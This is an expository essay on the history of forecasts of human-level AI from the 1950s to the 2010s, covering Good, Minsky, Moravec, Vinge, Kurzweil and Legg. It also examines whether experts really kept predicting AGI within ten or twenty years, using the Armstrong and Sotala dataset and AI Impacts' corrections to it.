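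Good (1962) made his next, more definite forecast in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, people could then build one with the intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine and ask it to design its successor. His guess for all this, "for what it is worth", was 1978. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

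Good added that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, people would have to settle for machines that translated languages and wrote poetry very quickly but without much inspiration. 1978 was also the middle of his earlier range, so he had not postponed his forecast. By the 1962 essay, the date was four years closer than it had been at the lecture.

In the 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". According to Muehlhauser, he considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Such a machine would exceed AGI, but Good did not think by much. He suspected that a machine of ordinary human intelligence could become ultraintelligent at double the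 cost.

Good had probably abandoned the 1978 date by the time he finished the article in May 1964. In it, he expected that people working very closely with computers would achieve enough "by say 1980" to attract large grants for further development. Such grants would hardly be needed two years after an intelligence explosion. The estimated cost had also grown. Simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a small fraction of this before the machine existed.

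*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) gives the last of his dates and proposes an association to deal with the dangers of such machines. Muehlhauser quotes the date as "c. 1994 ± 10", which agrees with the 1965 claim because 1994 is within the twentieth century. Good had therefore changed his mind substantially only once, and his date moved 16 years later in the 8 years between 1962 and 1970. No ultraintelligent machine had been built by 2004, the end of the range.

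### Minsky's own predictions

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 at the time and died 55 years later, in 2016. Because he said only that this "may" happen, the passing of those years could not prove him wrong.

In 1967 Marvin Minsky was much less guarded, writing that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation usually means 20 to 30 years, which puts the deadline between 1987 and 1997. The words "few" and "substantially" allow for some exceptions, but not enough to make the prediction correct, because computers in 1997 could not follow a simple story or hold an ordinary conversation.

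### The Life article of 1970

The forecast with the shortest timeline in this period is also attributed to Minsky, but he denied making it. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) was a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and a few months later it would be a genius.

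Darrach wrote that he had checked Minsky's timetable with other people working on AI. Many found it a little wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but he claimed that all of them agreed such a machine would come. He described most of the doubters he mentioned as engineers preoccupied with hardware. He admitted that other computer experts doubted that circuits would ever reproduce the finer parts of human psychology.

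Minsky objected as soon as the article appeared. Muehlhauser found accounts of a rebuttal by Minsky in two histories of AI, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called the quotation "made up". People at Stanford also complained, and Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

Raphael also disputed what Darrach claimed to have seen. The article opens with the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into rooms, finding a platform and pushing a ramp up to it. Raphael said the laboratory was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

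Darrach made other mistakes that are easy to check. He misspelled Shakey's name as "Shaky" throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that, with the right equipment, the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from the earth, drilling for samples and laying planks across crevices. Muehlhauser quotes a historian who said it could actually barely manage a straight corridor. *Shakey the Robot*, from SRI, the institute that built the robot, describes a machine that could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects, so the task with the ramp was at least the kind of thing it was built for.

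The project's own aims were also more modest than the article's claims. A proposal reproduced in *1967 – "Shakey"*, on the robot history website Cyberneticzoo, set out a programme for 1970 to 1980 to develop a machine that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment. The proposal said that such robots would perform tasks "normally thought to require human intelligence", but it was describing military reconnaissance.

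All this makes Darrach an unreliable source, but it doesn't prove that he invented this quotation. Muehlhauser could not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. In the 1997 interview, Minsky recalled that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, long after the boom had ended, when Minsky had good reason to remember himself as cautious.

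Minsky's signed writing provides a little more evidence. In 1967 he had expected a generation, so a forecast of three to eight years in 1970 would have been a large change. The article also reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain to the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Minsky might still have hoped for a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1978, but it seems more likely that Darrach overstated or misunderstood something he said. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless cite the article as an example of the claim that AI is just around the corner, and a reader who knows only the quotation would think that leading researchers expected AGI by 1978.

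### Licklider, Shannon and McCarthy

Other researchers gave no date for human-level AI, or gave very wide ranges. The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider argued in 1960 that the next stage would be close cooperation between people and computers. He cited a forecast by an Air Force study group that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He estimated that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

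Shannon, who had founded information theory and signed the Dartmouth proposal, accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain. But someone would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, and nobody could. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described function. He thought designing one might be very hard and require "very penetrating insights".

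Two years later Shannon did give some dates, though not for human-level AI. He expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from programs that used rules of thumb to search for solutions. He expected nothing spectacular in the same period from attempts to imitate networks of nerve cells, unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He thought machines that were cleverer than people and might take over were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. These forecasts look sensible in hindsight. Even his hint about a new type of computer was partly right, because today's neural networks spread their functions over many components, although they run on digital machines.

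The optimists did not persuade everyone. At a 1961 panel discussion John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky added that the IBM 704, a 1954 computer, might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. He was willing to bet that it could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

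It is unclear how cautious McCarthy was during the first boom. His estimate of "five to 500 years" sounds like the most careful of the founders' predictions, but Muehlhauser could trace it back only to a 1977 interview, after the boom had ended. In that interview McCarthy also said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A year later a reporter quoted him giving the same range for household robots.

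McCarthy may have been much more hopeful in the 1960s. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building "a fully intelligent machine in a decade". This is a later, secondhand account, and it describes a goal rather than a prediction. But based on it and McCarthy's later disappointment with Dartmouth, Muehlhauser guessed that McCarthy had begun with expectations similar to Simon's and Minsky's.

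### Dreyfus and the Lighthill report

Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial criticism of these expectations in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He observed that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded quickly with simple cases and then progressed much more slowly. Researchers thought the slowdown was temporary, but Dreyfus thought it came from a basic difference between how people think and how the programs worked.

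Dreyfus argued that a good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before counting out any moves. A listener uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, without first listing all its possible meanings. And someone who understands a problem sees which of its features matter. The programs of the day did none of this. They applied explicit rules to separate pieces of information, and Dreyfus did not expect more rules or faster searching to give them these abilities. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had some early success in distilling metals and concluded that they were close to making gold.

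Historians disagree about how good the report was. Muehlhauser had read that Dreyfus was badly misinformed, and expected to agree. After reading the report, he decided its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had barely responded to it, and those who did often misrepresented it. Armstrong and colleagues think Dreyfus could have changed the field for the better if he had been less hostile to the people in it.

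Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", although Muehlhauser shows that he meant a computer programmed with explicit rules. Taken literally, the claim was wrong, since language models run on digital computers and routinely handle ambiguous sentences. In the narrower sense he was mostly right, because nobody managed to write down all the rules, and researchers eventually made progress on these abilities with systems that learn from examples. Readers in 1965 had good reason to reject Simon's date, but they could not use Dreyfus's argument to predict when such systems would arrive.

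In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the public body that funded British science. He found that AI had not produced the results its founders had promised, and named the combinatorial explosion as one of the main causes. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities.

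Funders had begun to lose patience earlier. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or would soon be able to, and the government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. Minsky and Papert proved in a 1969 book that simple neural networks had serious limits, and funding for neural network research almost disappeared. Elsewhere the field kept growing. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found the MIT laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a new student in 1974, and Nils Nilsson, another of the Shakey project's leaders, later described the decade from 1975 as a boom. But by then researchers were putting their hopes in narrower programs.

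### How many researchers gave a date

Six statements from the period have a secure source, describe something close to human-level AI and give a time by which it would exist.

| Who and when | What would exist | Years ahead | Last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1958 lecture | A really useful artificial brain | 13 to 30 | 1988 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | Up to 20 | 1980 |
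| Good, 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science | 16 | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Up to 35 | 2000 |
| Minsky, 1967 | Machines that master nearly all of intellect | A generation, or 20 to 30 | 1997 |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 14 to 34 | 2004 |

So three named researchers gave a date, none of them said ten years or less, and all six dates passed without the forecasts coming true. Excluding Minsky's "generation", which is not a number of years, leaves two researchers and five dates. The count rises if weaker evidence is included. If Minsky did say "three to eight years", and if McCarthy's goal of a decade counts as a forecast, then four researchers gave dates, two of them said ten years or less, and eight dates passed. These counts exclude the unnamed colleagues who told Darrach "give us 15 years", for whom he is the only source.

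Even six overstates the number of clear misses, because Good made four of the forecasts and hedged them with phrases such as "odds on" and "more probable than not". A missed hedged forecast is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than a missed flat prediction. Only Simon and Minsky stated without hedging that machines would reach something like human ability by a certain time.

A wider search would probably find more forecasts. Muehlhauser found several missing from the main collection, and he warns that its compilers had gathered mostly what was easy to find. The collection has few forecasts from these years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted only eleven predictions made before 1980, apart from a 1972 survey whose typical answer was fifty years. The founders' forecasts were far too early, but the popular idea that experts in the 1960s kept promising AGI within ten years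 depends mainly on a quotation that Minsky denied and a goal that Moravec attributed to McCarthy long afterwards.

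## What was forecast between 1974 and 2019

Between 1974 and 2019, after the disappointments of the 1960s, few leading researchers gave any date for human-level AI, and the best-known futurists usually put it about thirty years ahead. Some people said ten years, but most had little standing in the field, and several were forecasting computing power or attached conditions. The common claim that AGI has been "ten years away" in every decade since the 1950s is therefore mostly untrue for this period.

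### Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation

In the early 1980s, people were excited about expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation work out which parts a customer's new computer needed. Such a program might have a rule to add a second cabinet when an order has more disk drives than one cabinet can hold. With enough rules, it could do a skilled employee's job, but nothing else.

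According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the expert system R1 was saving its owner about $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont used 100 expert systems and estimated that they saved $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers". The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. The Japanese plan was the closest thing in the 1980s to a promise of AGI within ten years. But "intelligent" could mean much less than human-level, and one textbook describes AI as one part of a broad effort that included chip design.

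Muehlhauser thinks the promises of these years were mainly about narrow programs. The historian Daniel Crevier similarly remembered that, although general AI might still be many years off, programs that captured an expert's decisions in a single field suddenly seemed close.

Two articles in *Fortune* support this reading. The first, from 1982, opened with the question of whether researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough". The rest described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work, and at the end the writer predicted many more years of work before computer thought rose above "the idiot level". Quoting only the opening would make the article look like hype. In the second, from 1984, the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but expected them to outdo human experts only in a few very specialised jobs. According to the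 article, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, thought the systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

Some customers expected far more than this. Schank described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies and believed that their programs held everything a person knew and behaved "just like a person". When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. So Muehlhauser is probably right about what researchers promised, but some of the people with money thought they were being promised something closer to AGI.

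### The 1984 panel

Schank told that story at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, during a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. Drew McDermott, who chaired the panel, asked the audience to imagine that within five years the American and Japanese programmes had failed, every start-up had closed, and researchers were renaming their projects to avoid any mention of AI. He said some people called this an "AI Winter". He didn't think it very likely, but he wanted his colleagues to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". Funding and confidence fell in the late 1980s, but not as far as in his worst case.

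The panellists disagreed about the danger. Ron Ohlander, from the US military research agency DARPA, thought the officials running government AI programmes were level-headed, and he expected funding to continue. Schank worried about large companies, which were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected their executives to complain to senior officials when the results disappointed them. He also thought researchers' expectations had become too low, because so many were building products and so few were working on the hard scientific problems.

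Schank also admitted that one of his own forecasts had failed. Ten years earlier, a colleague had told him that he was promising too much, and he had answered that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that fifty years might not be enough. So a researcher did say "ten years" in the 1970s, but he was talking about his own research goals, and nothing in the transcript shows that they amounted to human-level AI.

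### The hardware argument

The main collection of AGI forecasts comes from a search by contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. Hans Moravec made two of its three individual forecasts from the years between 1971 and 1992, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. All three came from a calculation with four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain.
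2. Work out what that much computing costs today and how fast the price is falling.
3. Decide how much somebody would pay for such a machine.
4. Find the year in which the price falls to that amount.

#### A worked example

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

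1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could carry out a few trillion instructions per second and cost tens of millions of dollars. If 3 trillion instructions per second cost $20 million, a brain's worth of computing cost about $670 million. Moravec thought that machines with human abilities would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, so the price had to halve about 19 times. He reported that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months in the 1980s and were by then doubling every 12 months. At those rates, 19 halvings would take between 19 and 29 years. This rough calculation gives a date between 2017 and 2027. Moravec worked from a chart of 150 computers and arrived at the 2020s.

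Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against the chess computer Deep Blue, which played about as well as the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that share, so the comparison adds little support for the estimate.

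#### How Moravec's date moved

Moravec had been making such forecasts since he was a doctoral student at Stanford. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), he estimated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. He expected computing to become 100 times cheaper in five years and another ten times cheaper in the next five. A million dollars would then buy the power of a million small computers, "putting human equivalence within reach".

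This is the clearest ten-year claim from the 1970s, though "within reach" is a cautious phrase and the calculation covered only hardware. The prices it implied were also far too low. A machine nearly as powerful as a PDP-10 would have cost about a dollar by the late 1980s. Moravec later recalled that a workstation with that much power cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s, though that price included a screen and other equipment.

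Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed how his expectations had changed:

| When | Estimate for the brain, in operations per second | Machine he had in mind | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | No new figure | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories received | In about 20 years |
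| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's forecast moved later mostly because he changed two judgements in his calculation, the price of the machine and the computing power of the brain, rather than because earlier forecasts had failed. The trend in computing prices was fairly steady. In 1974 he believed that they fell a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a $3 billion machine would take about 32 years to fall to $1,000, and raising the estimate for the brain a hundredfold adds another ten. Together these changes move the 1974 forecast from 1984 to 2026, close to the date he gave in the 1990s.

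#### Whether enough hardware is enough

The standard objection is that a powerful computer still needs a program. John McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral adviser, agreed, and thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI but that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In 1984 he still saw no problem in AI that would become easy just because computers were faster.

Moravec replied that faster machines help researchers find the methods. He compared AI to flight, where an aircraft with a weak engine has to be almost perfect to get off the ground, while a strong engine lets engineers fly a poor design and improve it. He had some evidence. Programs that could read most printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers became fast enough, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples followed once computers were about ten times faster. In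 Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computers mattered. He pointed out that if progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else.

The objection has held up well against Moravec's early figures. By 1998 supercomputers had exceeded his 1974 estimate of the brain's computing power, so his late-1970s forecast that computers would be powerful enough in about 20 years was right by that measure. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed his mid-1980s estimate of 10 trillion operations per second. But nobody had a program that could make any of these machines a human-level AI. Moravec fairly noted that robotics researchers did not have access to such computers, but his calculation had not allowed for the delay before they would.

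### Vinge, Kurzweil and Goertzel

In the 1990s, futurists who discussed these ideas on internet mailing lists began to make many more forecasts. Some of the best-known dates came from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge had read a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030".

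The thirty-year version of Vinge's forecast ran out in 2023, but the version given as a range does not end until 2030. The forecast was also broader than one about AGI, since he counted computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He based it largely on the growth of computing power. But he expected the software to be difficult, so he thought machine intelligence would probably arrive only after hardware had become considerably more powerful than the brain.

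Vinge also reported that experts at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how far computers were behind the human brain in computing power. Most agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand, while others thought single neurons might do so much computing that the gap was as large as a factor of ten billion. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, a thousandfold gap takes 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes 50.

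In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar estimates to make a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, so his deadline has not passed either.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is best known for his forecast for 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by then a computer would pass the Turing test by holding a conversation that judges could not tell from a person's. He put the singularity, a period of extremely rapid change brought about by superhuman AI, at around 2045. AI Impacts describes that date as largely an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, disputed the date in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. He thought that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind, which becomes harder to extend as it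 grows.

Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to check predictions on other subjects from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and found them surprisingly good. But Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate, which the researchers took as a reason to doubt his later predictions.

Lists of old forecasts can mix up dates for hardware with dates for AGI. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online collection, gives 2023 as one of Kurzweil's predictions from 2001, but 2023 was when he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain. The same list enters Moravec's 1988 book under 2010, although he remembered that in the mid-1980s he had predicted 2020 or 2030. The 2010 date was probably for a supercomputer and the later dates for a cheap machine.

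Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". His forecast depended on a large effort that never followed, so the absence of a singularity in 2016 does not clearly refute it. It is still a good example of the claims sceptics have in mind. His optimism was common at AGI conferences. When he and the writer James Barrat polled 60 participants at one in 2011, nearly half expected AGI before 2030.

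Armstrong and colleagues cite a blunter forecast from the same year. The futurist J. Storrs Hall claimed that within a decade AIs would be replacing scientists and other members of "thinking professions". This had not happened by 2021.

### Shane Legg's date

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has kept nearly the same predicted date for longer than most forecasters. In a 2011 interview, according to TIME, he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and he says he first made the prediction more than ten years before that.

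At the end of 2011 Legg kept his peak year of 2025 and his average of 2028, by then about 14 and 17 years ahead, and described the forecast as a log-normal curve, which falls away slowly through the later years. The spread of such a curve, σ, follows from these two numbers:

17/14 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ ≈ 0.36.

The 50% point is then 14 × e^(σ²), or about 16 years ahead, which is 2027. The same curve gives about a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2021, so in 2011 Legg, one of the more optimistic researchers of his time, thought AGI was very unlikely within ten years. His date has been less than ten years away since 2018 only because time has passed.

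Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. By this he meant a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019, separate neural networks had learned each of these skills, but no well-known system combined them all.

Legg still gives 2028 as his date, but he may now be forecasting a less capable AI than he was in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* page, the 2011 question was about AI roughly as good as humans at subjects such as science and mathematics. The 2028 date reported by The Decoder is only for "minimal AGI", and Legg now expects AI capable of exceptional scientific work some years later. If he meant that level of ability in 2011, his forecast has slipped by several years.

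### The deep-learning years

In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began to invest heavily in deep learning. Excitement about AI returned, but many prominent researchers still considered AGI remote. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. None of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, about two thirds said more than 25 years, and a quarter said never. Superintelligence is more demanding than AGI, so some of them may have expected AGI sooner.

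Other well-known people gave similar answers. Bill Gates said in 2016 that human-level AI would take at least five times as long as Kurzweil claimed. Kurzweil's date was then 13 years away, so Gates meant 2081 or later. For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford asked leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of being built, and the average answer was 2099. Only Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200, let him publish their names with their dates. Geoffrey Hinton, whose students built the network that won in 2012, said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

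### Who said "within ten years"

The table gives the best example from each decade, including the disputed ones from before 1974.

| Decade | Who said it | Standing at the time | Why the example is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Simon, 1957 | A founder of AI | He said "a visible future" and gave no number of years |
| 1960s | McCarthy, 1963 | A founder of AI | Moravec reported it 25 years later, as a goal |
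| 1970s | Minsky, 1970 | A founder of AI | He denied saying it |
| 1970s | Schank, 1974 | University researcher | He meant his own research goals |
| 1970s | Moravec, 1974 and 1976 | Doctoral student | He was forecasting hardware, and in 1974 assumed a huge project |
| 1980s | No clear case | | Japan's ten-year plan did not promise human-level AI |
| 1990s | No clear case | | Vinge's range began 12 years ahead, and Moravec's date was further off |
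| 2000s | Goertzel, 2006 | Well known mainly among AGI enthusiasts | He made it conditional on a great effort |
| 2010s | Hall, 2011 | Futurist | He did not lead AI research |
| 2010s | Legg, from 2018 | Co-founder of a leading AI company | He gave even odds, on a date he had set long before |
| 2010s | Kurzweil, 2019 | Famous inventor and futurist | He had set the date about twenty years earlier, and it has not passed |

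Only Hall made an unqualified forecast whose date has passed, and he was not a leading AI researcher. A more thorough search would probably find others, particularly on the futurists' mailing lists and in newspaper interviews. But the saying would be true of leading researchers only if the search found several such forecasts by them from the 1980s and 1990s, when most of them avoided giving dates.

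## Whether AGI is always predicted about twenty years ahead

The forecasts that MIRI's contractors collected allow a rough test of the complaint that forecasters always put AGI about twenty years away. Up to 2012, forecasters chose dates around twenty years ahead more often than other dates, and the typical distance shows little sign of having shrunk over time. But about two thirds of forecasters chose something else, and most of the forecasts came from a few small circles of people. Even if the typical distance had never changed, that would not prove that the forecasters were biased.

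### The 2012 count

The contractors, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, found 257 predictions about AI, including some arguments that machines could never think. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Few of these stated a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

- If a forecaster gave a range, he took the middle, so "between 2030 and 2050" became 2040.
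- If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
- He counted a survey as one forecast and used the median expert's answer.
- If a forecaster dated only something less or more than human-level AI, such as a childlike machine or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.
- He judged phrases such as "within thirty years" case by case, since they could mean a range or a deadline.

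These choices can produce a twenty-year forecast that nobody made. A forecast of "within forty years" would count as 40 years if Armstrong read it as a deadline, but as 20 if he read it as a range.

Armstrong and Sotala attributed 62 of the forecasts to experts, and 21 of those (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 33 they attributed to non-experts, 13 (39%) did. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts seemed no better than anyone else at predicting when AGI would arrive, and that recent forecasters were probably repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

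Armstrong chose the 15-to-25-year window after looking at the forecasts. In an earlier analysis, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), he started from the stereotype that people put any new technology 20 to 30 years away. The forecasts didn't fit that range very well, but he noticed that they did fit 15 to 25 years. Any list of forecasts has some ten-year stretch that is fuller than the rest, so choosing the window afterwards makes a cluster look more impressive than it is. The cluster was still large. Among forecasts of 75 years or less, 40% fell between 15 and 25 years, compared with about one in seven if they had been spread evenly.

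### The mistake about experts

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had eight columns for how the forecaster arrived at the date, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" column marked 62 forecasts, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts.

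That label seems to have meant that a forecast relied on an expert's judgement without further explanation. It would apply to an AI researcher who gave a date without reasons, or a journalist who repeated what researchers had told him, but not to an AI researcher who explained his reasoning. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, therefore counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Grace remarked that it is less surprising that experts and non-experts make similar predictions "when they are literally the same people".

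Those repeated names accounted for only a little over 10% of the data, and Grace found about ten entries that were clearly in the wrong group. The column therefore overlapped with real expertise, but not closely enough to support a conclusion about experts. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data with one meaning in mind, but a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong had given it another.

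Armstrong then counted again, using four groups that AI Impacts had drawn up. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Share giving 10 to 25 years | Share giving more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These groups look quite different, which is the opposite of the original finding, but they are tiny. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, in which case the 54% would be seven forecasts and the 13% would be one.

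The new count also makes the cluster around twenty years look weaker. In the original count, 36% of all forecasts fell in a window of about ten years. Armstrong's new window is about half as wide again and holds the same share. (AI Impacts had also edited the list in the meantime, so the two counts do not cover exactly the same forecasts.)

Sotala pointed out that the mistake did not affect the other evidence against the experts. They disagree widely, many of their predicted dates have passed without AGI arriving, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop good judgement at tasks like forecasting AGI. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts accepts that the disagreement shows many individual forecasts to be far off, but argues that the forecasts taken together could still be informative. If fifty people guess how many beans are in a jar, most of them will be wrong,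 but the middle guess may be close.

### Why expired forecasts can mislead

Armstrong and Sotala also relied on the resemblance between expired forecasts and the whole collection of forecasts. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this resemblance is weak evidence that forecasters have kept the same habits.

Suppose that 30 people make forecasts in 1980, another 30 in 1990 and another 30 in 2000. Each time, ten of them say that AGI is 10 years away, ten say 20 and ten say 30. At the end of 2010, with no AGI, somebody counts the forecasts that have failed:

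| Distance given | Forecasts made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 30 |
| 20 years | 30 | 20 |
| 30 years | 30 | 10 |

These forecasters never changed their habits, yet half of the failed forecasts were for ten years ahead, compared with a third of all forecasts. Short forecasts fail first, so failed forecasts should tend to be shorter than the rest. If the two sets look alike, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then later forecasters have probably been predicting AGI fewer years ahead than earlier ones did. But the similarity is weak evidence either way, because there were only 15 failed forecasts and Armstrong had noticed that they included no very long ones.

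### Whether the distance has changed

A direct comparison of early and late forecasts avoids this problem. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* excludes duplicates, surveys that had been counted as single forecasts, repeated forecasts by one person within ten years, and forecasts that did not seem to be about general AI. It adds a few that the original search had missed, for a total of 65. For each forecast, it records the earliest year by which the person had implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. "Within a hundred years" therefore counts as 100 years, whereas Armstrong's rules might have counted it as 50.

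The median distance on this list was 30 years. The correlation between the year of a forecast and its distance was 0.13, where 0 means no linear trend and 1 means that distances grew in a perfectly straight line. If every forecaster had named the same calendar year, the distance would have fallen by one year each year and the correlation would have been −1. With roughly 60 forecasts, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about a third of the time.

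The median predicted date for AGI moved from 2024 in forecasts made before 2000 to 2042 in those made since, so the forecasts show no sign of converging on a fixed date. This shift is the best evidence in the collection for the complaint that predictions of AGI keep moving later.

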